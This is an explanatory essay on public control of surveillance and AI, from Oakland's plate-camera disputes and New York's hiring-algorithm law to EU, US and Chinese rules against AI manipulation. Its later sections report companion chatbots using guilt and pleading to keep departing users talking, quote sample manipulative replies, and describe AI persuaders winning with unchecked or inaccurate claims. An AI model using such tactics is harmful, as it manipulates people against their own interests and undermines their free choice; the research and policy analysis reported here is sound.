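The council overruled the commission again in 2025. The Piedmont Exedra reported that in October the commission voted 4–2 against a larger contract with Flock Safety, which supplies number plate cameras. In December the council approved the contract 7–1. It would cost $2.2 million over two years, and the police had proposed adding 40 cameras to the roughly 300 already in use, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*. But eight months later the city still had not signed the contract. A local reporter interviewed in Oakland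 Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) could not find out why. He thought the police were probably using the existing cameras under an agreement with the state highway patrol.

The same reporter learned from the annual report that the ordinance requires that the cameras had recorded about 638 million number plates in 2025, or some 1.75 million a day. The commission lost the vote, but without the ordinance the public might never have learned that figure. The commission does not oppose everything the police want. In June 2026 its members unanimously backed changes to the policy on plate readers, according to its minutes (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026). They also asked the police to report on how well their wider powers to share the data with other city departments were working.

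Elsewhere, evidence of misuse has moved some councils more than general worries about privacy have. Mountain View ended its Flock contract after an audit found that federal agencies had been able to see its data without the local police knowing (Gokhale, 2025, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*). Santa Cruz and Santa Clara County ended theirs too. Richmond switched its cameras off as a precaution in December 2025, but its council voted 4–3 in March 2026 to extend the contract, partly because supporters said investigations had suffered (KTVU, 2026, *Richmond votes to extend Flock cameras amid privacy concerns*). In October 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (McWhinney, 2026) reported that most of San Diego's council now opposed the city's contract.

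### San Francisco's audit

San Francisco's ordinance requires the city's auditor to check whether departments obey it, and the result is the best evidence so far of how such a law works in practice. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025) found that the city had approved 53 use policies by August 2024. Another 31 technologies that departments already had when the law passed in 2019 still had no policy, and 22 of these belonged to the police. The law lets departments keep using equipment they already had until the city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, votes on a policy, so a department that never submits one faces no consequence unless somebody sues.

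San Francisco departments had filed annual reports on time for all 12 technologies that the auditors checked, but some were useless. The fire department wrote only that it had used its drones "according to policy". The police reported how many alerts their gunshot-detecting microphones had produced, but not how many were real. San Jose, which has a similar system, reported that 172 of its 270 alerts in 2023 were correct, 51 were false, and the rest were duplicates or unknown. San Jose had four full-time privacy staff and one part-time, while San Francisco had assigned one person to its whole ordinance.

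The law did not cover some of the most intrusive equipment. Because state law protects their investigations, the sheriff and the district attorney can exempt themselves by writing a letter, and together they had exempted 48 technologies. A GPS tracker therefore needs a policy if the police use it but not if the sheriff does. The auditors recommended that the city match its scrutiny to the risk, as San Jose does by sending only high-risk uses to its council. The supervisors disagreed, saying that the city already did this in practice and that treating every technology as risky was fairer to departments.

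### What became of the facial recognition bans

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Oakland was third, and more than a dozen others followed. Portland, Oregon, went furthest in 2020, when it also banned private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

Police have sometimes got around the bans by asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had requested at least five such searches, none of which produced a match, and that police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 but in 2022 allowed police to use it to identify suspects in violent crimes. In 2025 the Post reported that officers there had been receiving live alerts for two years from a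 private network of cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by, which the new rules did not appear to permit.

In March 2024, San Francisco's voters loosened the city's surveillance law by passing Proposition E, which lets the police use drones in vehicle pursuits without an approved policy, including drones with facial recognition. It also lets them try out any new surveillance technology for a year before proposing a policy, and keep using it until the supervisors vote on the policy. The auditors thought these exemptions undermined the law's protections. But voters approved them directly, so this was also a democratic decision. People who want more public control over surveillance cannot assume that the public will want less surveillance.

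### New York's task force

In 2017 a New York councilman, James Vacca, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of the programs they used to make decisions about people, such as which school a child attends. The council passed a milder law that created a task force to recommend rules. The mayor's office appointed officials, academics and campaigners to the task force in May 2018.

The law did not require agencies to give the task force information that was proprietary or might interfere with police work, and the city never gave the members a full list of the systems it used. In April 2019 two members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the information scientist Solon Barocas, told the council that they could not make useful recommendations without examples. The members also argued about what counted as an automated decision system, which is hard to settle in the abstract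 because a broad definition can include an ordinary spreadsheet.

The final report, published in November 2019, gave general, non-binding advice and named no systems that the city should change or stop using. The mayor created a post to manage the city's algorithms, and a 2022 law required agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they used. The council could have required these reports before setting up the task force.

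### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers private employers. A company that uses software to score or screen job applicants in the city must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines start at $500 for a first violation and can reach $1,500 for later ones.

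The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a program selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the program, although an applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination suit.

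Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit results from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Some of the rest may have been breaking the law, but many may not use such software, and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer whose manager glances at every score could conclude that the manager makes the decision. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is true.

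The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department mostly waited for complaints and had received two in two years. This approach was unlikely to work, because applicants rejected by a program seldom know that one was used. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department agreed to make most of the changes the auditors recommended.

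### Asking the public how AI should behave

Companies began consulting the public about AI itself in 2023. That May, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams with ideas for letting people help decide the rules AI systems follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tested methods such as video discussions between strangers and software that looks for common ground among thousands of opinions. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not be binding. One Project, which campaigns for binding citizens' assemblies, complains in *How to Make AI Serve the Public* that they never were. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. Where their views differed from its published rules for the models, it made some changes and declined others.

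Anthropic went a step further by training a model on the public's answers. It normally trains its models to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. In Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment of 2023 with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans wrote the principles for one version:

1. The organisers recruited people who roughly matched the American population in age, sex, income and region, but left out those who knew nothing about AI chatbots.
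2. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The software sorted people who voted alike into groups, and two groups emerged. The researchers kept statements that had support in both.
4. They removed duplicates, reworded the statements as instructions, and trained a small model on them.
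5. They trained a second model on Anthropic's own principles and compared the two.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more stress on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on a test of nine kinds of social stereotype. These results are good evidence that a company can use the public's principles without making its model worse, but weaker evidence that the public's values made the model fairer, because the two constitutions also differed in length and wording. Anthropic had not promised to use the result in its products, but it later adopted one of the public's principles.

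Taiwan's government was closer to making policy when it consulted people. In March 2024, when many scam advertisements used faked videos of celebrities, its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. It picked about 450 volunteers who reflected the population and had them discuss online fraud and AI-generated deception in small video groups. The participants strongly supported making platforms check who was paying for an advertisement and holding them liable for losses if they didn't. The ministry was not obliged to agree, but in July the legislature passed a fraud law with similar requirements. Since many people were already angry about the scams, the legislature might well have acted anyway.

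Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. They gave ministers recommendations on how Europe should use and regulate AI. By then the EU's AI Act was nearly finished, so the panel could do little to change it, and no government had promised to follow its advice.

### The Democracy Levels

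These exercises handed over very different amounts of power, though all of them can be described as democratic. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose a scale to tell them apart, modelled on the one engineers use for self-driving cars. The scale measures how much of a decision an organisation has passed from its own leaders to a democratic process.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
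|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the leaders decide alone |
| L1 | Gives advice when the leaders ask for it, on a question they choose |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the leaders change or veto it by a method fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision, provided it is feasible and within the agreed subject |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition is met, such as the launch of a new model |
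| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

A higher level is not always better, since a binding vote by a badly briefed panel could be worse than good advice. The framework also assesses whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the organisation can carry out their decision, and whether the public trusts the process.

Ovadya and colleagues think the Anthropic experiment arguably moved the company from L0 to L1, because the public's answers informed the development of its models. With the same recruitment, website and votes, the experiment could have reached L2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would edit the statements and on what grounds it could reject them, and it would have reached L3 if the company had promised to adopt the result.

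The scale fits Oakland's commission less well. By law, every new surveillance technology must go to the commission, so its reviews start automatically, as at L4, but its advice has only the force of L1. In the framework, automatic initiation comes after binding power. In Oakland it has been valuable even without binding power, because officials cannot avoid an awkward review by not asking for one.

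### What surveys say

Surveys find broad support for regulating AI, but the answers depend on the wording. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules, 9 per cent chose speed and the rest were unsure.

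In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked whether people were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent said not far enough and 21 per cent said too far. Among AI experts, 56 per cent also said not far enough. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that 72 per cent of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent about two years earlier. Eighty-eight per cent thought it important that the government or a regulator be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

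The Gallup result is the most informative of these because its question mentioned a downside. But none of the questions named a specific rule or the people who would lose from it. San Franciscans would probably have told a pollster they wanted safeguards on facial recognition, yet in 2024 they voted for Proposition E.

There is less evidence on whether people want to make the rules themselves. One Project cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 66 per cent of Americans supported citizen panels that help to set AI rules. One Project does not give the poll's wording, and "help to set" could mean anything from L1 to L3.

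### Majorities and minorities

A public that controls technology may use that control against people it dislikes. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley gives the example of a town that votes on everything anyone wants to build there. If 80 per cent of residents are Catholic and 10 per cent are Muslim, the Muslims may never get permission for a mosque. He sees a similar impulse in some campaigns against AI. He argues that a vote would abolish a product that a quarter of people like and half hate, but that a decent democracy should leave that quarter alone. He also warns progressives that chatbots would become much more conservative if the public voted on their values.

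Masley accepts that people may demand some control over AI when it involves dangerous weapons or companies that become too powerful. Ovadya and colleagues reach a similar position from the other side of the debate. They would leave most choices to individual users, and they see the strongest case for a collective decision where a choice seriously affects other people who cannot easily opt out. By that test, a town has little reason to vote on whether a resident may use a chatbot to write letters, but a much stronger case for voting on number plate cameras, because people driving across Oakland cannot opt out of them.

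The method of counting can also protect a minority. If Polis divides 1,000 people into groups of 900 and 100, a statement supported by 90 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one has 830 votes, while a statement with 70 per cent support in both has 700. A simple majority count would rank the first higher. Polis can instead multiply the two groups' rates of agreement, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the first statement and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for the second, so the second ranks higher. The Anthropic experiment used a measure of this kind. It protects only minorities whose votes differ enough for the software to place them in a separate group. A few deaf participants scattered across both groups would get no extra weight, and rights that a court will enforce would protect them more safely than any way of counting votes.

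Companies may also be unable to tolerate the public they consult. In 2019 Google set up an outside ethics board for AI that included the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Employees and activists objected to her views on gay and transgender people, other members left, and the board collapsed in about a week. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who had worked on the idea, said in an interview quoted by Masley that Google then lost interest in outside oversight. A representative panel would include many people with views like those of the Heritage president.

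### Consultation as cover

A company or council can also hold a consultation so that a decision it has already made looks legitimate. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that firms can co-opt public participation. In July 2026 the council of Costa Mesa, California, heard four hours of testimony on its Flock cameras. Dozens of speakers opposed them and one, a former police chief, defended them. The council then voted 6–1 to keep the cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Costa Mesa will keep Flock Safety cameras* (2026).

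The vote is weak evidence that the hearing was a sham. People who stay at a council meeting past midnight are not a representative sample of a city, and the councillors also had to consider residents who stayed at home. They also decided to ask Flock for stricter limits on data sharing, which was one of the speakers' main complaints. A panel chosen by lot would have made it easier to tell whether the council was ignoring the public or only the people who attended.

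Selecting people by lot does not solve the problem if the government can choose which of their recommendations to accept. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–20 citizens' convention on climate change without filtering them. He then immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many more, which infuriated members of the convention. One Project calls the recommendations "binding", but they were not. Still, because Macron had made his promise publicly, journalists and voters could compare it with what he did.

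Ovadya and colleagues offer their scale partly for this purpose. If a company has to state before a consultation whether the process is L1 or L3, it cannot later claim that advice it was free to ignore was the public's decision. Stating the level remains voluntary for companies. Oakland's council can also ignore its commission's advice, but it must by law do so in a public vote, which residents can hold against members at the next election.

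## Laws against manipulation by AI since 2019

People who vote on rules for AI have to make up their own minds, and AI systems now take part in many of the conversations that inform their decisions. In February 2019 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, warned that software trained on personal data could influence people's emotions and choices without their noticing. Its ministers called on governments to hold a public debate about how to distinguish permissible persuasion from unacceptable manipulation.

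Few laws dealt with that boundary at the time. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) observed that governments regulated gambling and addictive substances heavily but not online manipulation and addiction. The Council of Europe set up a committee in September 2019, which concluded a year later that existing law was inadequate for AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021). The European Union, several American states and China have since written rules that use quite different tests.

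### Why manipulation is hard to define for a machine

A court can ask a salesman what he was trying to do, but it is harder to question software, which may manipulate people even if nobody designed it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four features that a definition of manipulation might use, all of them hard to establish: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

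An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram of how the system's actions lead to its reward. If a video app is rewarded for minutes watched, one path runs from the videos it picks, through the viewer's habits, to the reward, so the app has an incentive to change those habits. But it is often unclear what belongs in the diagram, since a person's beliefs and preferences do not separate neatly. Manipulation can also arise without such an incentive, because a language model can pick up manipulative lines from the novels and web pages it learns from. And a system may never act on an incentive, perhaps because it had too little training to discover that influencing people increases its reward.

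A requirement of intent would separate systematic manipulation from accidents. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending something if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. One proposed test treats an action as intended if the system took it, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its goals better. Applying this test requires knowing the system's expectations and goals, which a language model does not store in a form anyone can simply read. Examiners could instead change the circumstances and observe how the system responds. If the system switched to flattery when users stopped responding to guilt, chance would be a poor explanation. Researchers have not agreed on how much evidence of this kind would be enough to show intent.

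Manipulation is covert, unlike persuasion, in which a person knows about the influence and accepts it, or coercion, in which she knows about it but does not accept it. Covertness is hard to measure because people who are asked what they noticed tend to agree with whatever the researcher suggests, and even a system's designers may not know what strategies it has learned. It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of for influence to count as covert. She might know that she is talking to an AI but not that its makers trained it to keep her talking.

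To show harm, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For a news feed, the alternative might be a feed sorted by date, a competitor's feed or no feed. People's opinions also change for other reasons. Whether a shift to the left or right counts as harm is a political question. A law that dropped the harm test and banned all deliberate influence would also ban a program that teaches mathematics, because the program has to change what pupils believe.

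Carroll and colleagues think precautions are probably justified because nobody can rule out that AI systems already learn to manipulate people. They recommend audits, better measurement and more democratic control.

### From the 2021 draft to the final ban

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its version of the ban on manipulation was narrow, and the final text, adopted in 2024, differs in several ways.

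| | Draft of 2021 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal only | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Aim or result | Used "in order to" distort behaviour | Has "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Any "significant harm" |
| Protected groups | People vulnerable through age or disability | The same, plus people in "a specific social or economic situation" |

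Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, expected the draft to have little practical effect. They found officials' examples of manipulation close to fantasy: an inaudible sound that kept lorry drivers at the wheel for too long, and a talking doll that led children into dangerous games. They noted that the draft required intent to distort behaviour, which few companies would admit. A company could also sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation.

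They objected even more to the harm test. Harm from technology often builds up slowly, without any single event that looks serious, and the draft ignored harm that arose from how a service's users affected one another. EU consumer law already banned commercial practices likely to distort people's economic decisions, so the new rule added little. They suggested legislators look at Canada's privacy law, which allows companies to use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

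The European Parliament pressed for the wider list of techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Legislators also removed the need to prove intent. But they kept the harm test and raised its threshold from harm to significant harm, so they addressed only part of the criticism.

### How Article 5 works

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes. Two days later came the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which explain how officials should read them. The guidelines do not bind the courts. Under Article 5(1)(a), a practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

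1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques include flashed messages like those James Vicary claimed to have shown in 1957. Manipulative ones typically exploit biases or emotional weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done.
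4. The changed behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique through the behaviour to the harm.

Article 5(1)(b) replaces the second condition. It bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not require that the system impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

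The law does not require intent, although it uses the word "purposefully". The European Commission deals with this by looking at the technique rather than anyone's motives. A system that learned manipulation from its training data, or because users gave manipulative answers better ratings, can break the law even if nobody wanted it to. The Commission's guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on this point. The guidelines make an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken suitable precautions. An inspector therefore does not have to prove what a company wanted, but still has to distinguish a pattern of manipulation from an accident. Counting how often the behaviour occurs may be the most practical way to do this.

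National product-safety authorities enforce the bans, and anyone who thinks a company has broken them can complain. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies above a turnover of €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a small company that makes a companion app and has a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €1.4 million. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are the heaviest in the act.

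### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Most earn money from subscriptions, advertising or extras, so their owners have a reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment when a user tries to leave.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections, 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 trials for each app, another AI model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion, said it was leaving and recorded the reply. Two people sorted the replies into types such as guilt, pressure to answer, and hints of something the user would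 miss.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) |
| Replika | 62 (31%) |
| Character.ai | 53 (26.5%) |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) |
| Flourish | 0 |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let people leave. The audit is good evidence of what the apps did but not of why. Several apps host huge numbers of characters, many created by users, so some of the pleading may come from a character's description rather than from the company. Carroll and colleagues' difficulty with intent applies here.

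In an experiment testing whether the replies worked, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, then sent a farewell. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
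| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

People wrote more after all five replies than after the polite goodbye, but not because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the last reply, and anger helped to explain the effect of all five. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, so some of the extra messages were further attempts to end the conversation.

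The experiment has limits, since its participants were paid, had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and said goodbye on the researchers' instructions. Its results still suggest that a regulator who waited for complaints would hear mostly about the cruder tricks. The most effective reply drew the fewest negative reactions, in only 4.1 per cent of the conversations that continued after it. The imaginary grab drew negative reactions in 32.6 per cent of the conversations that continued, and it kept people talking for less time.

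Some of these replies are easier to call manipulation than others. A friend who mentions having one more thing to say might really have something to say, and that would be ordinary conversation. The same line is manipulative if an AI companion has nothing to add and uses the line whenever someone tries to leave.

### Applying the ban to a chatbot that pleads

Suppose a company sells a companion app in Germany. Most nights, when a user types that she is going to bed, the app answers that it exists only for her and needs her to stay.

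The company supplies an AI system in the EU, so the first condition is met. The plea is not subliminal, because she can read it. It is probably manipulative, since it plays on guilt, and it may also be deceptive if it misleads her about what will happen to the companion when she logs off. The law also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so it can apply even though she sees what the app is doing. The company may reply that nobody wrote the line. If an audit found similar pleas in more than half of all farewells, as with PolyBuzz and Talkie, it would be hard to call them incidental. At a lower rate, such as Chai's, the company's precautions would matter more.

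Distortion is harder to show. The plea to Jessie's users added about 26 seconds. If the woman says goodbye once a day and the effect never wears off, that comes to about 2.6 hours a year (26 × 365 ÷ 3,600). The guidelines exclude minor influence, and an extra half-minute saying goodnight looks minor. But someone who has confided in an app for months may find the plea much harder to refuse than a stranger in an experiment did, or she may have learned to ignore it.

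The outcome probably depends on whether the harm is significant, and going to bed a little late is not enough. But the European Commission gives a similar example, in which a companion app makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. It also accepts that psychological harm can build up over time, which partly answers Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's complaint. An authority would need evidence that dependence was likely and that the pleas contributed to it. The company would point to her loneliness before she downloaded the app, and the guidelines exclude causes that a company could neither foresee nor control.

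The ban would probably not apply if the user were a healthy adult who found the pleas annoying, but it might if she stopped seeing her friends and began to harm herself. If the user were 13, Article 5(1)(b) would give the authority a stronger case. The guidelines describe children as particularly prone to form attachments to AI, and treat some harms as significant for them that might not be for adults. A lonely or recently bereaved adult is also vulnerable, but the article protects only the groups it names. A lawyer could argue that bereavement is a "specific social situation", but it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

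### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence on AI's power to change opinions concerns something much closer to ordinary argument than to emotional pleading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Their partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell them which. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win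 up to £1,000.

The AI beat every group, leading the debaters by 4.6 points and randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2. Coaching 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place improved their results too little to distinguish from chance. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

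The researchers think the AI won mainly by making more factual claims. It made about 37 in a conversation, compared with 12 when they slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Thirteen groups is a small number, and wordier persuaders also differ in other ways, but the results from the slowed-down AI support the same explanation.

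In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy discussions. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The participants were also paid to have a long conversation with a stranger, which few voters would do for a political campaign. The results might differ face to face, or with a persuader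 whom people already trusted.

Much of the persuasion measured in the experiments was legitimate. The researchers told the AI to provide information, and people who hear good arguments may be right to change their minds. The worrying findings are that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied. A persuader who overwhelms people with claims they have no time to check is exploiting a weakness in their reasoning, even if the persuader means well.

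Article 5 would not cover most of this. A campaign chatbot that invented statistics would be using a deceptive technique and might well change someone's vote, but a changed vote alone would probably not be enough harm for the article to apply. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harms as the main types, and mention broader harm to society mostly as something that can make those harms worse.

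AI developers have begun to test for manipulation separately. In March 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published experiments in which about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, investments or health with one of its models. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations and gave it only a goal in others. It used more of the tactics when told to, and it could change people's beliefs and decisions, though it was least successful on health. How often it used the tactics did not reliably predict how much people changed, so an inspector who counted manipulative sentences could reach a different conclusion from one who measured their effects. Because the researchers instructed the model, the experiments are weaker evidence of what it would learn to do in a product whose owner rewarded it for keeping people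 talking.

### Rules on design and on companions

Other laws avoid some of the problems with Article 5 by regulating a product's design or requiring particular safeguards.

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to choose freely. A typical case is a service that is much harder to leave than to join. A design can break the rule without causing significant harm. However, the rule covers only services that spread their users' content to the public, so an app for private conversations might fall outside it. It also does not apply to practices covered by EU consumer or data protection law.

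Consumer law may be the better tool against AI companions that plead with users to stay. An authority need only show that a practice is likely to change the decisions of an average consumer, and Commission guidance from 2021 counts continuing to use an online service as such a decision. The Future of Privacy Forum says that obeying laws such as the Digital Services Act can help a company show that it complies with Article 5 of the AI Act. But a system that Article 5 does not ban can still break consumer law.

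American states have concentrated on suicide and children. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules. It also requires that children be reminded every three hours to take a break, and it lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. An early version of the bill would have stopped companions from giving unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, as a slot machine does, but legislators removed that provision. The final law would also allow a companion to plead with users repeatedly, as long as they knew it was a machine.

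In 2026, Washington State's legislature considered a bill, HB 2225, that addressed the problem much more directly. It listed manipulative techniques that AI companions should not use with children, including expressing loneliness or guilt when the user wants to end the conversation. An inspector could test for that by sending companions a few hundred farewells, as De Freitas and colleagues did, without having to prove harm or intent. But a company could switch to a technique that the bill didn't list.

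China has had national rules for AI services that imitate human personalities in force since 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have barred companies from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. Services would have had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and companions would have had to let users leave easily and stop when asked. The draft would also have banned content that endangered national security or spread rumours. A government that censors political speech can therefore write sensible rules on companions, but its citizens have little say in how it distinguishes protecting them from manipulation from controlling their opinions.

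The rules would treat the German user's companion quite differently:

| Rule | What an authority would have to show | Is the plea to a healthy adult legal? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative technique, distorted behaviour and significant harm | Probably |
| EU consumer law | Likely effect on an average consumer's decision | Doubtful |
| Digital Services Act | A platform whose interface manipulates users | Yes, if the app is not a platform |
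| California's SB 243 | Missing disclosures or safeguards | Yes |
| China's draft of 2025 | Obstructing the user's exit, or designing for dependence | Probably not |

### Enforcement so far

As of early October 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under either of the AI Act's bans on manipulation. The bans are less than two years old, and authorities could not issue fines for the first six months, so the absence of fines is weak evidence about whether companies obey. The known cases against companion apps and manipulative design have relied on other laws.

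Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025, mainly because the company lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and did not check their ages. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. One of its three findings was that X's blue tick deceived people, because anyone could buy it without X meaningfully checking who they were. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless feed, automatic playback and notifications were illegally addictive, which TikTok disputed.

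In the United States, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, which claimed that Amazon had tricked people into joining Prime and made it hard to leave. The same month, the agency ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots, especially for children. That inquiry could produce internal evidence that outside researchers cannot get, such as whether a company knew that making users feel guilty kept them talking to its chatbot.

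The harm in the Amazon case was easy to measure because the company had records of each payment customers made for subscriptions they did not want. Harm from AI companions is harder to measure because people who spend too long with one may lose sleep or friendships, and those losses do not appear in billing records.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of these laws argue that persuasion is central to politics, and that a government that can ban manipulative speech will be tempted to silence effective opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues' results strengthen this objection, because if AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, a ban on unusually persuasive AI would stop people from hearing arguments and facts they might want. American courts have been sceptical of such laws. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material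 because it violated the First Amendment.

Supporters of regulation reply that a law can control how a product behaves without judging opinions. A rule that a companion must stop when its user says goodbye does not restrict what it says before then. American law also gives no protection to misleading advertising, and a plea designed to keep a paying customer online is more like advertising than a political speech. In September 2025, an appeal court let stand most of a California law restricting personalised feeds for children. It blocked a section on hiding the number of "likes", which it thought regulated content.

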